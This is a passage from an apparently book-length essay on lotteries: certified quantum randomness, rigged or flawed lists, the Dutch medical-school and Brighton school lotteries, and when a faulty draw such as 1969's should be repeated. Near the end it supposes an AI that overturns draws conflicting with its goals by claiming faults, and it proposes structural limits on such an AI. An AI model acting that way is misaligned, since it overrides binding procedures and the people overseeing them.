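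If the stations fix all their answers in advance, they can satisfy at most three of the four combinations of questions, so they win at most 75 percent of the time. Stations that measure entangled particles, whose properties are linked in a way that only quantum physics allows, can win about 85 percent of the time. A rate reliably above 75 percent is as close to proof of objective randomness as anyone has come. If the stations did not know the questions in advance and nothing travels faster than light, such a rate shows that the answers did not all exist beforehand, so nobody could have looked them up, however much they knew.

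In 2025 physicists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the University of Colorado Boulder opened a public beacon based on this test, called CURBy. In its first 40 days it produced certified numbers in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Also in 2025, a team including JPMorgan Chase and Quantinuum certified random numbers from a quantum computer that it accessed over the internet. The team sent the computer problems that ordinary supercomputers could not have solved in the time allowed, so the answers could not have been faked.

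Few applicants for a school place could check any of this. A bowl of capsules is much easier to rig than a pair of entangled photons, but parents can stand around it and watch. Tukey thought a table of random numbers would be better than a bowl, but he accepted that a public lottery still needed a bowl for at least part of the draw. A town could add the beacon's number to one that a parent draws from a bowl. The result would be sound if either part was, and parents could watch the draw from the bowl.

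### An honest draw from a bad list

The sociologist Alexander Shkurko points out in *Social Randomization* that a draw may not be fair or impartial if one party controls the list of alternatives. Perfect random numbers don't prevent this. For example, a town could use a certified quantum beacon to draw from a list that includes only the mayor's friends.

A list can also be unfair by accident. Elster describes a court case about jury selection in Atlantic City. The list had about 180,000 names, but only 130,000 people there were of the right age, so almost 40 percent of them had two chances of being called. Officials also sorted names by their fifth letter, so some panels had many people with Jewish names, such as Wiseman and Feldman, or Italian ones. The court held that this violated the defendant's right to a jury from a representative cross section of the community.

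Small changes to a list are hard to notice. Suppose 100 children apply for ten school places, and a clerk enters his nephew three times under different spellings. The nephew's chance rises from 10 to 27 percent, while every other child's falls only from 10 to about 9.8 percent. Something like this happened on a large scale in the H-1B visa lottery, where several companies would register the same worker to improve the odds. In 2024 the immigration service began counting each worker once, no matter how many employers registered them.

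Publishing the list before the draw, as the draft boards did in 1940, is the best protection. If names must stay private, as with kidney patients, each patient could receive a code and check that it appears on the published list. But she could not tell whether somebody else had two codes, so an outside auditor would have to compare the codes with the medical records. No proof can show that the organizers chose the right odds. Whether an orphan should have two tickets, as in Georgia's land lottery, depends on what people deserve, and a town has to settle that by argument.

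### When the losers ask for reasons

Even an honest draw from a good list may not be left standing. Elster says that an equal chance seems acceptable while the coin is in the air, but when it lands the loser may protest that nobody gave her a fair hearing. He also imagines a general who chooses his plan of attack by tossing a coin so that the enemy cannot predict it. This may be the best possible decision, but the general will have trouble defending it if the attack fails, so he may prefer a more predictable plan that he can explain.

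Elster argues that people want reasons for what they do and will invent them if they have to. He writes, "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." He cites the historian Keith Thomas's suggestion that industrial firms use barely relevant statistics to justify investments that are really guesses. People also dislike close decisions, since they may regret them later, so they reweigh the considerations until one option looks clearly better. Drawing lots takes away this comfort because it amounts to a public admission that nobody knew what was best.

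The Dutch lottery for medical school is a good test of this explanation. For decades it gave applicants with better grades better odds, but even the best could lose. In 1996 an applicant whose school-leaving grades averaged 9.6 out of 10 lost, and there was a public outcry. From 1999 applicants with an average of at least 8 got a place without a draw. The lottery ended in 2017, and medical schools then chose students by criteria such as tests, grades and motivation. Critics complained that this favored young people who could afford coaching or had parents who knew what to say. Since the 2023–24 academic year, Dutch universities have been free to use lotteries again.

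Elster's explanation does not fit the 1996 protest very well. Her average of 9.6 was a real reason to admit her, and the people who said so were not performing a ritual. The 1999 change addressed their objection by taking the clearest cases out of the draw, as Jain and colleagues later recommended for algorithms, and the lottery survived for another 18 years. Elster's explanation fits the abolition better. Judging the motivation of hundreds of capable 18-year-olds gives a university a reason to offer those it rejects, but it may not predict who will be a good doctor.

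In the H-1B lottery, the demand for reasons came from the government, which wanted more visas to go to highly skilled and well-paid workers. The weighted draw it introduced in 2026 gives these workers better odds but measures merit imperfectly. The odds depend on wage levels, which compare a salary with others in the same occupation, so a senior worker in a modestly paid field can have better odds than a beginner who earns more in a better-paid one.

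In 2007, Brighton's council decided to use a lottery for oversubscribed secondary schools, and national newspapers and philosophers joined the argument over it. Saunders attributes unease about such lotteries to a wish for equally good schools, but that was probably not the only cause here. A *Guardian* report he cites was headlined "War over school boundaries divides Brighton", which suggests that many parents were angry about the boundaries as well as the draw. Families that had paid extra to live near a popular school lost a nearly certain place, and would have objected to any rule that took it away. The council has since changed its admission rules in other ways, but it still breaks ties at random.

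These cases suggest that a lottery is most likely to survive if nobody in it has an obviously stronger claim than the others. It also helps if the alternative has visible faults. The Dutch lived with selection for several years before they allowed lotteries again. A society with very accurate predictions would have a harder time keeping a lottery, because the losers could point to a forecast showing they should have won.

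### Which bad draws should stand

People often use "bad draw" to mean either a bad result, as when the weaker of two good applicants wins, or a faulty procedure, as in 1969. If officials can cancel a draw because they dislike the result, they have taken back the choice they gave up. Suppose an official's nephew has a 10 percent chance of a job, and the official may order one new draw without giving a reason. The nephew's chance rises to 19 percent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1). With ten new draws it would be 69 percent, and with no limit he would be certain to get the job. Borges takes this to the extreme in Babylon, where "No decision is final". A draw that sentences a man to death leads to further draws, which may replace the sentence with a treasure.

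A society should therefore let a bad result stand but correct a faulty procedure. The two can be hard to tell apart afterward, because people who lost will look for faults. If they run twenty independent tests on a sound draw, and each test gives a false alarm one time in twenty, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The organizers should say in advance which tests they will use and what else would cancel the draw, such as a missing name or a broken seal. Whoever decides whether to cancel should see the evidence about the procedure without learning who won.

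By this standard, the United States should have repeated the 1969 draw. The evidence included both the numbers drawn and the officials' own account, which showed that they had hardly mixed December's capsules. The government also had evidence early. Johnson and colleagues quote a December 13 memo to Henry Kissinger, then the president's national security adviser, reporting less than two weeks after the draw that the lottery had favored the capsules that went in last. The government corrected the method for the next draw but let the first result stand. In a new draw, men born in January would have lost only an advantage that the fault had given them. A year later the case for a new draw would have been much weaker, because by then many men had gone to war or made plans around their numbers.

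A repair should also change as little as possible. Fienberg reports that when the 1940 draw ended, officials had only 8,994 of the 9,000 numbers. They held a "little lottery" for the missing six and added them to the end of the list, leaving the rest as it was. This was generous to the men with those numbers, who would be called last, but it saved millions of others from waiting for a new draw.

Some results should not stand even after a faultless procedure. If a patient wins a kidney but becomes too ill to benefit before the operation, it would be absurd to give it to him. A hospital can prepare for this by drawing a full ranking of patients at the start, so that the kidney goes to the next person and no doctor has to choose. By contrast, if a repeat offender in Aleatoria's Penal Lottery draws the death sentence for stealing a bicycle, the state should refuse to carry it out because nobody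 should have put that ticket in the draw. It should then remove the ticket for everyone, since otherwise it would spare only the offenders officials happened to pity.

An AI acting for a society would need the same rules but would be harder to hold to them. As the case of the mother with one treat showed, an optimizer that values only final outcomes has no reason to respect a draw once it is over. Its designers could tell it to value keeping the promise to abide by a draw. But if they made a mistake, the AI could probably find a plausible fault in any draw whose result conflicted with its goals.

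It would be safer to divide the work so that one body keeps the list, another supplies the random number, and the AI carries out the result with no power to cancel it. Ferreira and colleagues describe blockchain software whose rules no single person, including its creator, can change once it is running. This would stop an AI from quietly replacing a winner, but it would also enforce a mistake in the list. The software should therefore wait a few days before a result takes effect, so that an independent panel can check the procedure once and cancel the draw only for a fault on the published list.

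Sometimes a fault comes to light only after people have acted on the result. Suppose a town learns in November that its school lottery left out forty children by mistake. By then the winners have started school and made friends, and they did nothing wrong. The town should leave them where they are and hold a separate draw among the forty for extra places, as many as they could have expected to win in September.
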